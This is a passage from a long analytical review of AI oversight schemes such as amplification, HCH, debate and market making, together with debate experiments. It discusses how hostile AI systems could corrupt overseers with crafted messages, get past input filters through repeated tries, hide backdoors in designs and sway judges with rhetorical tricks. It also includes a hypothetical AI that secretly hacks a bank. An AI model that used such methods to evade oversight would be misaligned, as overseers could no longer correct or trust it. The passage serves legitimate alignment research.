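Even if the definition were right, the formula would allow very slow progress. The first five bits a subquestion discards only make up for the choice among 16 subquestions and the factor of one half. If each subquestion discards ten bits, the guaranteed reduction is five bits per level, so it takes 15 levels to get from 100 bits to 27. A full tree with 16 branches at each of 15 levels has about 10¹⁸ end points. This is a worst case, because some subquestions would be easy to think of directly and many pieces would be repeats. But Christiano gives no proof that every question can be split in this way.

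A question with low complexity can also be harmful, because complexity depends on how often somebody would come up with the question, regardless of its effect on a reader. If one common sentence could corrupt an overseer, it would count as simple, and no amount of splitting would protect against it. Testing therefore has to establish that simple questions are safe.

### What a test of 10⁸ questions relies on

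Christiano feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He doesn't know where between these numbers attacks would start to appear. Nobody has measured either figure, and both are intuitions about a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist whom colleagues have briefed on every danger they can think of.

He does argue that developers could test the smaller number. A person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. At this rate, ten people would take 50 years to write 10⁸ questions.

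For the remaining factor of 50, Christiano relies on each attempt at generating questions being able to produce many of them, and on testers needing to try only those that look like possible attacks. He also suspects that testers who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by random sampling. Ten people could do the equivalent of 10⁸ random tests in less than three weeks if the true factor is 1,000, but would need five years if it is 10. He would also have dedicated teams of attackers do some of the work, and mix the tests with ordinary training data collection.

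The factor of 10 to 1,000 is a guess, and it probably depends on the type of attack. Testers can look for manipulative arguments because they know what manipulation is like, but if some apparently meaningless string could disturb a reader, they would have no idea which strings to try. To recognise a successful attack, they would also need someone else to watch how the overseer behaves afterwards, because a corrupted overseer may claim that nothing has happened.

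A clean result would also not rule out rare failures, because random tests can miss them, as they do in an audit. A test of 10⁸ random questions would miss an attack with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per question 99% of the time. A group that then handled 10¹² questions of the same kind would encounter the attack about 100 times, and a single corrupted member might be enough to spread it.

The questions asked in use may differ in kind from those sampled in testing. Christiano's µ represents someone who isn't trying to cause harm. A hostile AI system could search for a message that looks innocent but leads some member of the group to ask a harmful subquestion, and a random sample would be very unlikely to include that message. Christiano answers that the attacker controls only the original message, and members see only simple pieces of it. This works if every simple piece is safe, including those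 that rarely come up by chance, so the testers need to check a complete list.

### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

AI safety researcher William Saunders pointed out in 2018 that people discussing amplification had two kinds of overseer in mind. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day for each task. He can read as much of the material as time allows, look at the answers to his subquestions, and accept any request in ordinary language. The main requirement is that he tries to be helpful. A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Both the question he starts with and the answers he gets back must come from this set, though he can pass along other material without looking at it.

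Saunders converted Christiano's two numbers into more familiar units. The conversions are approximate:

| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possibilities | About 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in an image with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English are based on less than three bits per word, because the preceding words make each word easy to guess. Even with this low estimate, which allows more words than a higher one would, a 50-word contract clause exceeds the number that Christiano considers unsafe. The lawyer who reads ten clauses is a high-bandwidth overseer, and a low-bandwidth overseer couldn't read a single clause. An overseer under such a tight limit must lose some abilities.

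The limit has to cover everything a copy sees before it finishes its task. Suppose each message comes from a list of 10⁸ possible messages, and a copy reads its question and then three answers. It could see any of 10³² combinations, which is more than Christiano's unsafe number. An attacker could spread a persuasive argument over several messages, each harmless by itself. Keeping the total at 10⁸ would require each of the four messages to come from a list of 100.

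### Replacing the overseer with a table

Saunders noticed that a lookup table could replace the overseer if the set of inputs is finite. Developers could record his response to every input in the table, which would then do the same work, at least if he always responds to an input in the same way and remembers nothing between tasks. So if a group of low-bandwidth overseers could perform some task, many copies of a lookup table could perform it too.

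At 30 seconds per entry, 500 people could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in about a year. This would be expensive but possible, and it would replace a random sample with a check of every input. A table of 10³⁰ entries is possible only in principle. If all eight billion people in the world each wrote one entry per second, they would need about four trillion years to fill it.

When a language model replaces the person, as in amplification, developers could also use a complete table to check the model's response to every input. Running all 10⁸ inputs at 1,000 per second would take just over a day. An exhaustive check is impossible for a model that accepts any text, and users regularly find prompts that get around the safety training of such models.

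The equivalence also changes the reason for expecting the scheme to be safe. Saunders describes three ways to picture the people in HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves. In the first, an ordinary worker called Bob, hired through a website, receives questions in plain language and does his best. The reasons for trusting the system are that Bob means well, thinks as people normally do, and writes messages that others can read. In the second, a safety team led by Alice writes a table of 100 million questions, with subquestions for each and a short program to combine the answers. In the third, Alice's team writes a manual, trains Bob to follow it and checks his work. Bob then acts as a compressed version of a table too large to write down.

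Saunders thinks Bob's good intentions don't explain why a very large group of Bobs would stay safe, because they might hand control to a dangerous computation without realising it. In the second and third cases, safety depends on whether Alice's team has found rules for reasoning that work in every situation. Nobody can frighten or convert a table, so an attack on it can succeed only by exploiting a bad entry. But the table lacks Bob's common sense. It fails on a misspelled question that Bob would understand, unless Alice has added an entry for that misspelling. She could add many such entries, and others that check for signs of trouble, but she has to anticipate the trouble. The restriction therefore gives up much of what made amplification attractive, which was that developers could rely on human judgement in situations they had not foreseen.

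### Good members, bad group

A group can misbehave even if nobody in it ever does. Christiano describes two ways this could happen.

The first is that ideas or habits compete inside the group. Suppose members use the methods that other members recommend. A method that encourages people to recommend it will spread, whether or not it gives good answers. After enough rounds, the surviving methods may together form a system that pursues its own goals. This can happen without anyone planning it and without a bizarre message. Some patterns of thought may spread because they appeal to ordinary human tendencies, and people may restore them when a message gets garbled.

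Limiting what members may read makes it harder for such patterns to spread through them. However, members also pass along material of any length that they never read. Harmful instructions could travel through the group in this material, and the group could carry them out one small step at a time.

Second, the group can build a dangerous optimiser out of steps that each seem reasonable. One member asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which action is best according to that description. The group is now searching for the action that scores highest on an approximate account of the user's values. If the account is wrong, that action may score highest because of the error. The user might have preferred the group to ask him before doing anything drastic.

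Testing the members one at a time can't rule this out. Each gate in a circuit does something harmless, but together the gates can compute anything, and so can the members of a group that follows a lookup table. The restriction may make the problem worse. A high-bandwidth overseer who reads the whole plan might notice that it harms the user, but a low-bandwidth one sees only a word or two and can't tell what the plan is.

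Christiano thinks that security and reliability amplification can probably deal with the first problem, because they apply to groups as well as individuals. The main thing he lacks is a way to analyse such groups. He is more cautious about the second problem. Solving it requires overseers who understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous and avoid them, and he expects that to need progress in theory. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it with today's understanding, but he isn't counting on it. With a lookup table, the people who write it would need this understanding before the scheme starts.

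### Filtering inputs instead

Hubinger doubts that a low-bandwidth overseer could achieve very much, and would rather deal with strange inputs by filtering them out. The overseer could then read long messages, provided that they passed some check first. Several kinds of check are possible:

- Overseers follow a rulebook that forbids risky methods, such as searching through all possible texts for the one that people would approve of most. They reply that they can't safely answer when a question falls in a forbidden area.
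- Further copies read the records of each member's work and remove members who show signs of corruption. This roughly doubles the cost.
- Two models debate whether a message is too manipulative for the overseer to see, which Saunders suggested.
- A program learns what uncorrupted people normally say and flags anything unusual.

A filter has to block attacks while letting useful messages through, so a person or program has to examine each message. If a person does this, the attack can corrupt him instead. If a program does it, an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. If a filter stops 99.9% of attacks, an attacker with 1,000 attacks different enough to count as independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. The cryptographic results on filters that use little compute also mean that we can't rely on a program much weaker than the attacker to catch every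 attack.

Flagging unusual messages is difficult because people change their minds for good reasons. A program that has learned an overseer's present opinions might flag a sound new argument as an attack. To allow for honest changes of mind, the program has to predict which arguments would persuade an uncorrupted person after further thought, which is close to the judgement the overseer was supposed to supply.

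Filters and fixed sets differ mainly in how they handle a message nobody has considered before. A fixed set excludes it, while most filters let it through unless they find something wrong with it. Saunders has suggested intermediate designs for debate. In one, debaters may use only sentences from a library that people wrote in advance, or single direct quotations from a human-written text. In another, a sceptical judge discards anything he doesn't understand, and a model that imitates him discards anything unlike its training data. These designs would let a judge read whole sentences, but there would be far too many possible sentences to test one by one.

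Christiano also thinks developers might be able to keep a high-bandwidth overseer and make the trained model secure by optimising its worst-case behaviour, even if the overseer remains vulnerable. Alternatively, developers could use a high-bandwidth group only once, to write the rules for a low-bandwidth overseer. A group of 10¹⁵ people might be large enough to write these rules and still be unlikely to meet an attack, even if a group of 10²⁰ would almost certainly meet one. Developers could inspect the rules before using them. But if an attack had corrupted the group, the rules could contain the same attack, and inspecting them would expose the developers to it.

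## Whether debate and amplification keep their power under the restriction

An overseer who sees only a word or two at a time can do very little alone. Amplification and debate have to make up for this by combining an enormous number of tiny judgements. Christiano asks whether a group of such overseers is still *universal*, by which he means roughly that a large enough group could match any reasoning that works. The word can stand for three different properties:

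- Computation: the group can carry out any computation.
- Human skill: the group can do whatever an unrestricted person can do.
- Knowledge: the group knows whatever the AI system it oversees knows. Christiano calls his version of this property *ascription universality*.

The restriction affects these properties very differently. A group might be able to run any program, yet translate French badly and miss a backdoor in the computer design it is reviewing.

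### Passing on data unread

Suppose every message in the group comes from a list of 10⁸ messages, and copies may send only messages they have read. The client's opening question must then come from the list, so the group can answer at most 10⁸ different questions, however many copies there are. There are far more possible contracts than that, so the client can't show the group which contract he means.

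Extra copies also stop changing the answers once the group reaches a certain size. This assumes that a copy always handles the same question in the same way, as Saunders's lookup table does. If answering a question requires the answer to that same question further down the chain, the consultations never end. A chain of more than 10⁸ questions must contain a repeat, so any chain that ends is no longer than that.

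This changes if copies may pass on material they haven't read. Christiano calls such a design *meta-execution*, and the labels that stand for unread messages, such as [1], *pointers*. Suppose a copy receives the question "Does [1] contain the word [2]?", where [1] is the contract and [2] is "loss":

1. The copy asks whether [1] is empty. If it is, the copy replies "no".
2. Otherwise, it obtains the first word of [1] as [3] and the rest as [4], without reading either.
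3. It asks another copy whether [2] and [3] are the same word. That copy has the two words compared one pair of letters at a time.
4. If they are the same, it replies "yes". If not, it asks a new copy "Does [4] contain the word [2]?" and passes on the reply.

No copy sees more than two letters of the contract. There are 676 possible pairs of letters, so a table of about 700 entries is enough to search a contract of any length. The same wording recurs for every word, but the chain ends because [4] is shorter than [1]. The group can also give long answers. A program asks for the first character of the reply, then for the reply without that character, and so on.

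A table of four entries can carry out each step of any computation. One such table is the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any circuit. An XOR gate takes four of them, so about four million copies, each taking two bits as input, can find the parity of a million bits.

Each copy contributes almost nothing to the result. Somebody has to decide which bits go to which copy, and that wiring contains everything specific to the computation. The wiring can also be supplied as data. Some universal machines have rules that fit in a table of a couple of dozen entries, and a group of copies with such a table would run any program included in the material it passes on. This power does not show that the group can judge whether a contract is fair, because a box of electronic components has the same power.

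The people who write the table therefore have to put the right program into it, or the group has to find one. If each of 10⁸ entries contains one reply from a list of 10⁸, the table holds about 2.7 billion bits, or 330 megabytes. A language model with 100 billion 16-bit weights is 600 times as large. Replies with several subquestions would make the table a few times larger. The group could instead try programs one after another and keep whichever gets the best results, but it might then run one that nobody understands or one that an attacker hid in the unread data.

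Debate about a circuit also keeps its power under the restriction. A judge who uses cross-examination reads only about log *n* bits for any problem in PSPACE/poly. If software follows the pointer to the disputed gate, the judge sees only three bits and the gate's type. There are 16 types of two-input gate and eight combinations of three bits, so the judge needs a table of only 128 entries. Debating a contract this way is harder because somebody first has to turn "this clause is unfair" into a circuit, or into questions a word or two long.

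### Complexity classes for oversight schemes

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate by replacing the human with a polynomial-time algorithm and assuming perfect play. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* applies this method to other schemes. In his definition, a scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimally trained model answers correctly. The human doesn't have to be able to check the answers.

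The table compares a list by Irving with the one in Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. From smallest to largest, the classes are PSPACE, EXP (also called EXPTIME), NEXP and R. R contains every yes-or-no problem that an algorithm can solve with no limit on time or memory.

| Scheme | Irving | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Amplification without pointers | PSPACE | EXP |
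| Amplification with pointers | Not listed | R |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Market making without pointers | Not listed | EXP |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

Both answers for amplification without pointers can be right, depending on how deep the tree of consultations may go. If its depth is polynomial, a computer can work through one branch at a time with polynomial memory, which gives PSPACE. Hubinger allows exponential depth. In his proof, one copy works out the state of a computation after step *i* by asking other copies about step *i* − 1. Every question stays short because even in a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a step number is only about 100 bits long.

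Hubinger proves only that each scheme reaches at least the class he gives, but amplification without pointers can't go beyond EXP. If messages have polynomial length, there are only exponentially many possible questions, so a computer could fill in a table of all the answers in exponential time. Under the restriction, every question must come from a fixed list of 10⁸ messages, so amplification without pointers can answer only a fixed number of questions and doesn't reach PSPACE or EXP.

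Hubinger uses pointers to have the copies run a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The copies hold the tape as linked data, and at each step a copy needs to see only the machine's current state and one symbol. Any particular machine has finitely many combinations of these, so a low-bandwidth overseer can carry out each step as well as anyone else.

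With cross-examination, debate can decide any problem in NEXP, because the judge can question copies of both debaters about an exponentially long proof that nobody writes out. Because the debaters compete, this result relativises, unlike the theorem that a verifier can also decide any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who can't communicate.

In market making, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and a second model earns a reward for finding arguments that change the prediction. Suppose the question is the sum of eight numbers. The second model can argue that the first one predicts *x* for the first four numbers and *y* for the last four, so the total must be *x* + *y*. The person checks only that one addition. If the predictions for shorter lists are right, the correct total is the only prediction that no argument can change. When arguments can cite other predictions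 through such pointers, Hubinger's proof covers every computation that eventually stops. Without pointers, the whole argument would have to be short enough for the person to read, and market making would reach only NP.

Irving doubts that R is the right class for market making once practical obstacles are considered, although he has no formal model of them. For example, the proof ignores the limit on how much human data developers can collect. He also points out that replacing the judge with an algorithm removes chance. A debater who is losing might gamble on a risky lie with a human judge, but a fixed algorithm always reacts to the same lie in the same way.

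These doubts are reasonable. R includes computations that would take longer than the age of the universe, and no trained model could be close to optimal on all of them. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so arguments about optimal models don't show that real ones are safe. Another replied that the classes are only an analogy. People can solve small examples of problems that are hard in general, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that counts as easy in theory. Irving still expects a scheme that reaches a larger class to give people more help in noticing problems, other things being equal. But with pointers, even a group of NAND gates reaches R, so reaching R is weak evidence that a scheme would be good at oversight.

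### Skills that need the whole sentence

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's proposals, objected that people have skills they can't divide into pieces. Someone who has learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence by reading it, but can't write down the rules he uses. His skill works only on whole sentences, so he can't split the translation among copies of himself who each see only two words.

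For example, *Il a posé un lapin à son avocat* means "He stood up his lawyer". The literal translation is "He put down a rabbit for his lawyer", or possibly "for his avocado", since *avocat* means both. A fluent reader doesn't notice either literal reading.

Christiano concedes the point, but he would divide the task anyway and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds of amplification, the group might know no French at all and only be able to suggest looking the words up in a dictionary. He calls the result an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

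Christiano replies that the group can still learn to use outside expertise. A good dictionary describes a rabbit under *lapin*, and the group could find that entry letter by letter. A professional translator would be more useful, but he would have to read the whole sentence, so an attack could corrupt him. Christiano accepts that the group would have to weigh this risk against the benefit, but he hopes at least to keep the problem separate from training the AI.

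Dai extends his objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Understanding a request and being corrigible may both depend on the same kind of skill as translating a sentence. To help somebody, a person works out what they want, notices when their words are ambiguous, and judges when to ask before acting. Dai expects a restricted overseer to take requests too literally without realising it. In his example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know that the user would object.

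Christiano answered that this would be a failure of competence, and that the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack to stop the user from correcting it. He thinks that a competent system would avoid such an obvious mistake, and that people can recover from many mistakes as long as the system doesn't resist correction.

Dai also doubts that outside experts solve the problem. The group may corrupt the experts by showing them long messages, and would then be learning from corrupted people. Showing them short pieces instead would give the group only part of what they know. He adds that if the copies do little more than carry out literal instructions, developers might as well train a model on the experts directly.

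His dilemma applies most clearly to living experts. A dictionary printed before the AI existed can't contain an attack designed for this overseer, although an attacker might still influence which page the group opens. But the group must also understand a request before it can choose an expert to consult, and old books help less with that.

The discussion under Dai's post shows how easily people misunderstand one another even without a restriction. Christiano had warned against getting a description of the user's values and then asking "What behavior is best according to those values?" He explained in the comments that a copy should instead ask what to do given its best guess about those values, which leaves it a reason to check the guess with the user. Dai and another reader had both misunderstood the warning after reading the full essay, and Dai estimated that more than 80% of readers would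 too. A copy that sees only a few words would be even less likely to notice the difference between the two questions, unless the people who wrote the table had anticipated it.

### Arguing down to one pixel

People can also recognise a cat without being able to explain how they do it. Christiano tried to show that a restricted overseer could still classify pictures, using a game inspired by Irving's ideas about debate. Two players see an image and try to convince a judge who doesn't:

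1. One player says that the image shows a cat, because the animal has pointy ears.
2. If the other player disputes this, the first says that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background.
3. They continue with simpler and simpler claims until they disagree about a single pixel.
4. The judge looks at that pixel.

If each exchange halves the disputed area, 20 exchanges narrow a million pixels to one. If the image has 16 shades of grey, the judge can see only 16 possible values when checking that pixel. Christiano played three rounds and concluded that the honest player can win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that amplification could classify images by working through the same claims in reverse, from pixels to edges, ears and cats.

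Three informal rounds are very little evidence, and the game tests only categories that people can describe. Dai replied that people can tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to describe the difference. In that case, the players could agree on the shade of every pixel and still disagree about whose face it was, and no single pixel would show who was right.

The judge also learned a lot before he looked at any pixel. Another player of such games reported that players conveyed most of their information by drawing boxes around the ears, eyes and nose. A judge who studies the boxes sees much more than one pixel, and he relies on his own knowledge of what cats look like. To restrict him fully, the designers would have to put that knowledge into the table, including the rule that pointy ears suggest a cat. In 2018 OpenAI described an experiment based on a similar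 game, in which the judge sees only a few pixels that the debaters choose.

### Knowing what the model knows

A group of copies with the NAND table can run any computation, so it could run a language model's entire circuit. It would then produce the same outputs as the model without learning anything about why the model produced them. If the model designed a computer with a backdoor, the group would reproduce both the design and the backdoor. If asked whether the design was safe, the group might repeat the model's reassuring answer.

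In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what is missing. He compares the beliefs of an overseeing system *A* with those of a computation *C*. *A*'s beliefs are whatever it says when asked. *C* might answer questions dishonestly or not at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327, and would have output 0 if the number were not prime. An observer can say that the program "knows" that 113327 is prime, without claiming that it has a mind.

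Christiano doesn't require *A* to be more accurate than *C* about everything, because even a bad guesser is sometimes lucky. He asks instead which of the two an observer would trust. Write 𝔼¹[*X*] for *A*'s estimate of some quantity *X*, 𝔼²[*X*] for *C*'s estimate, and 𝔼 for the observer's own expectations. *A* *dominates* *C* for this observer if, for every bounded quantity *X* and every suitably simple statement Φ about the two sets of estimates,

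𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Whatever the observer learns about the two sets of estimates, his best guess for *X* is what he expects *A*'s estimate to be. For example, let *X* be 1 if a computer design is safe and 0 if it isn't. *A* gives a 90% probability that the design is safe, while the model's internal calculations imply 20%. If the observer learns both numbers and puts the probability at 90%, he trusts *A* over the model. If he puts it at 50%, he thinks the model's calculations may reflect something that *A* missed, so *A* doesn't dominate the model.

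No fixed system can dominate every computation, so Christiano considers a family of systems, with a system *A*[*C*] for each computation *C* and more resources for more complex computations. The family is ascription universal if *A*[*C*] dominates *C* for every *C* and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to *C*. He hopes *A*[*C*] needs to be only slightly more powerful than *C*, for example a tree of consultations with a few times *C*'s budget.

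How hard it is for the group to match a model depends on how the model reasons. Suppose training produces a program that uses the rule "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". If the group can see the training data, it can apply the rule, find that the rule predicts well, and come to believe it. A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to match, because the group has to work out which atoms make up Bob before it can learn anything about him. Christiano worries most about programs that work well in practice for reasons nobody can explain.

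The restriction makes the definition of ascription universality hard to satisfy. To trust *A* on every question, an observer must think that *A* knows everything he knows. A woman who recognises her brother in a photograph won't defer to a group that can't recognise him. So if people have any knowledge that they can use only on long inputs, a low-bandwidth group can't be ascription universal from their point of view. Christiano doesn't think that removing the restriction would make the group universal, because he expects people who read arbitrarily complex inputs to behave badly on some of them.

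Christiano suggests judging the restricted group from an *impoverished perspective*, that of an observer who also lacks the knowledge that depends on long inputs. A commenter saw no reason to trust such an observer over oneself. Christiano compared the situation to learning that somebody who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do well. The AI might still cause a disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thinks people should be fairly happy with the news. He also considers his definition's dependence on a point of view a defect and hopes somebody will find a better definition.

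The comparison is reassuring about deliberate sabotage, because an AI that planned a chemical disaster would have to know the chemistry, and a group that dominated the AI would know it too. But the group only has to match knowledge that the impoverished observer has reason to trust. If an AI can read people's faces and this observer can't tell that the ability is reliable, the group can meet the definition without knowing what the AI learns from a face.

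### A small core for reasoning

If a low-bandwidth group is universal, then the questions that are simple enough to be safe make up what Christiano calls a core for reasoning. Using a table of responses to these questions enough times could produce reasoning of any sophistication. Unlike the NAND table, this table would also have to contain the methods for breaking problems down. If people are universal, then a core exists, since it could consist of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. But no one could test a set that large. Nobody knows whether 10⁸ questions would be enough, and Christiano thinks finding a small core requires a better understanding of intelligence.

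Assuming that amplification works well, Christiano gives even odds on whether it will use an explicit core that researchers understand or a messy one learned from people. An explicit core would be easier to analyse and might make it much easier to verify a trained model. He expects an explicit core to describe how people work out answers to philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, rather than to contain the answers themselves. The study of how people do this is called metaphilosophy.

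Saunders worries that developers would have to finish this work before they could use the scheme. They would need ways of splitting tasks that are both safe and effective, and a more exact definition of corrigibility. They would also need a method for philosophical questions that gives good answers when a lookup table carries it out. For decision theory, that could mean writing down what makes a theory good, which theories to consider, and the prior probability of each.

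Developers with a high-bandwidth overseer could put much of this off. Copies could summarise the considerations behind a difficult decision, and a sensible person could then decide without an explicit theory of decisions. Saunders therefore thinks "learning to reason from humans" doesn't describe the low-bandwidth version, because people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from the result. He became more nervous about Christiano's approach when he realised it relied on low-bandwidth overseers. His one reason for hope is that describing a procedure for finding the right theory may be easier than finding the theory.

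There is little evidence to test these opinions against. Dai said that the field desperately needed fully worked examples of meta-execution, and that the one Christiano had given him lacked detail. He was reluctant to try one himself, because if he got stuck, he wouldn't know whether he had made a mistake or the task was impossible. Another commenter guessed that a group with a very large budget could outperform human intuition on enough kinds of problem to make the approach worthwhile, but expected the individual tasks to be tiny and to need an enormous amount of structure. Saunders points out that if high-bandwidth overseers fail, low-bandwidth ones will fail too. If ordinary people failed to solve hard problems by dividing them up in experiments, that could therefore be evidence against the restricted version, but a success wouldn't show that the pieces could be made small enough.

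## Experiments with judges who see only part of the evidence

### A few pixels of a digit

Experiments on debate usually hide the picture or text that the debaters argue about from the judge, which is a milder restriction than Christiano proposed. Irving and colleagues began in 2018 with a game played and judged by software. Two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and each claimed it showed a particular digit. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that couldn't see the rest of the picture. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose to reveal pixels that supported their claims.

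The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from pixels picked at random, and they used its accuracy on random pixels as the baseline:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change his claim | Debate, liar must commit to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

A lying debater who can change his claim wins if the judge names any wrong digit, but one who must commit at the start has to defend a single wrong digit throughout. When the judge sees four pixels, requiring commitment raises the judge's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, more than twice the gain from debate without commitment. Cross-examination relies on the same kind of commitment.

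In the test behind the 88.9%, a picture counts as a success only if the honest debater beats all nine possible lies about it. If the judge tossed a coin for each lie, the debater would succeed on fewer than one picture in 500.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have had a line. Irving and his co-authors think this rule probably explains the pattern. Limiting what a judge may see can therefore remove evidence that one side needs.

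This judge is a poor model of a human judge. It learned from random pixels and treats pixels chosen to mislead it the same way. A person might wonder why a debater showed only the edge of a stroke, just as the judge in Glazer and Rubinstein's model infers something from a weak reply. Before each move, the debaters' search program also tried 10,000 continuations and checked how the judge would respond to each, which nobody can do with a person. But nobody can flatter or confuse this judge with words. Some of these differences favour the honest debater and some favour the liar, so the results don't predict how well people would judge.

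The baseline, randomly chosen pixels, is also weak. A single honest adviser would pick more informative ones, so some of the improvement may not come from having an opponent. Irving and his co-authors also played an informal version with people, using pictures of cats and dogs.

### Stories the judge can't read

Later researchers replaced the picture with a story. Two debaters read the story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the question, the answers and the debate, but not the story. Many of these trials use QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer.

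*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that early trials with human debaters who had only one or two turns each didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues succeeded with language models as debaters, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges also became more accurate when models practised debating against themselves.

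Consultancy looks bad in many of these comparisons partly because researchers often assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts such an adviser will be right 50% of the time, however well the adviser knows the story. If the adviser could choose his own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would be too. The comparison therefore measures how well debate protects a judge from an adviser who is often dishonest. That matters for safety, but we learn little from it about ordinary advice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in Michael and colleagues' trials, many judges went wrong when a human adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

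Hiding the text also gives the debaters an easy way to help the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much less accurate a judge is without the text. Language models judged whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims that people had already labelled. With the document, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50%) was between 77.5% and 79.5%. Without it, their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%. A frontier model without the document did worse than a mid-tier model with it. The loss varied with the material. For summaries of long documents, seeing the source raised the score only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

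A debater can recover much of a 20-point loss by quoting the right sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage in the QuALITY trials shrinks when the judge can read the passage. They infer that some of the improvement came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments. This supports using debate to direct a busy reader to the right page. It is weaker evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow it.

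Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, returned to Khan's finding about persuasive debaters. They wrote 35 sets of debating instructions in seven styles, such as rational argument, appeals to authority and deception. Debaters used these instructions to argue about stories hidden from the judge, and a language model rewrote the winning instructions to produce the next generation. After 20 generations, instructions that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89.

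That figure comes from a small model and ten questions, and it includes a style that the researchers deliberately kept inept. A few very bad debaters can produce a high correlation even if persuasion and truth are unrelated among the good ones. In another run, with 100 questions, deception overtook rational argument in the last two generations. Reedi and his colleagues call their result relatively weak evidence that debate between perfect players would reveal the truth.

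### Evidence that nobody checks

Adhikari and Lapata (2025) write in *Debating for Better Reasoning* that debaters in the reading trials could cite passages and so show the judge parts of the story. As with a revealed pixel, a debater can choose which passage to cite but can't invent one. Adhikari and Lapata tested debate without such evidence. Their judge was a language model that can't process images, and it had to settle disagreements about pictures between models that can. It read their arguments and their descriptions of the picture but couldn't check either.

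They used four vision models with seven billion parameters each and three collections of questions, ranging from simple perception to university-level problems. Each model defended the answer it had given, and the debates covered only questions on which two models disagreed:

| Vision model | Its own accuracy | Judge's accuracy, consultancy | Judge's accuracy, debate | Debate's advantage over consultancy |
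|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% | 12.8 points |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% | 7.0 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 0.6 points |

Debate can therefore help even when nobody verifies the evidence, but it helps a lot when the adviser is bad and hardly at all when the adviser is the best of the four. The judge also gets two descriptions of the picture in a debate and only one in a consultancy, so some of the advantage may come from the extra description. The judge has 32 billion parameters and may reason better than the models it judges. The experiment therefore tests a capable judge that can't see the picture, whereas AI oversight will often involve a judge that is less capable than the debaters.

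### People as judges in 2026

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge debates about detective stories they hadn't read. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The models described the case, then gave their arguments and then rebutted each other, with one speech per side at each stage. Their instructions allowed them to interpret the story's facts but not to invent any.

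The researchers then used a rhetorical trick to rewrite the arguments and rebuttals of one side, sometimes the right side and sometimes the wrong one. They lengthened the speech, added jargon, used fallacious reasoning, or repeated an early claim so that it would dominate the judge's thinking. The study used four stories and 68 debates. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for the right answer.

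On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Each trick's estimated effect was between 7 and 11 points, but the groups were too small to establish the effect of any single trick. The researchers had screened the tricks on six language models and kept only those that changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction. Unscreened tricks might have a smaller average effect. A model that practised on human judges for millions of debates might find more effective tricks.

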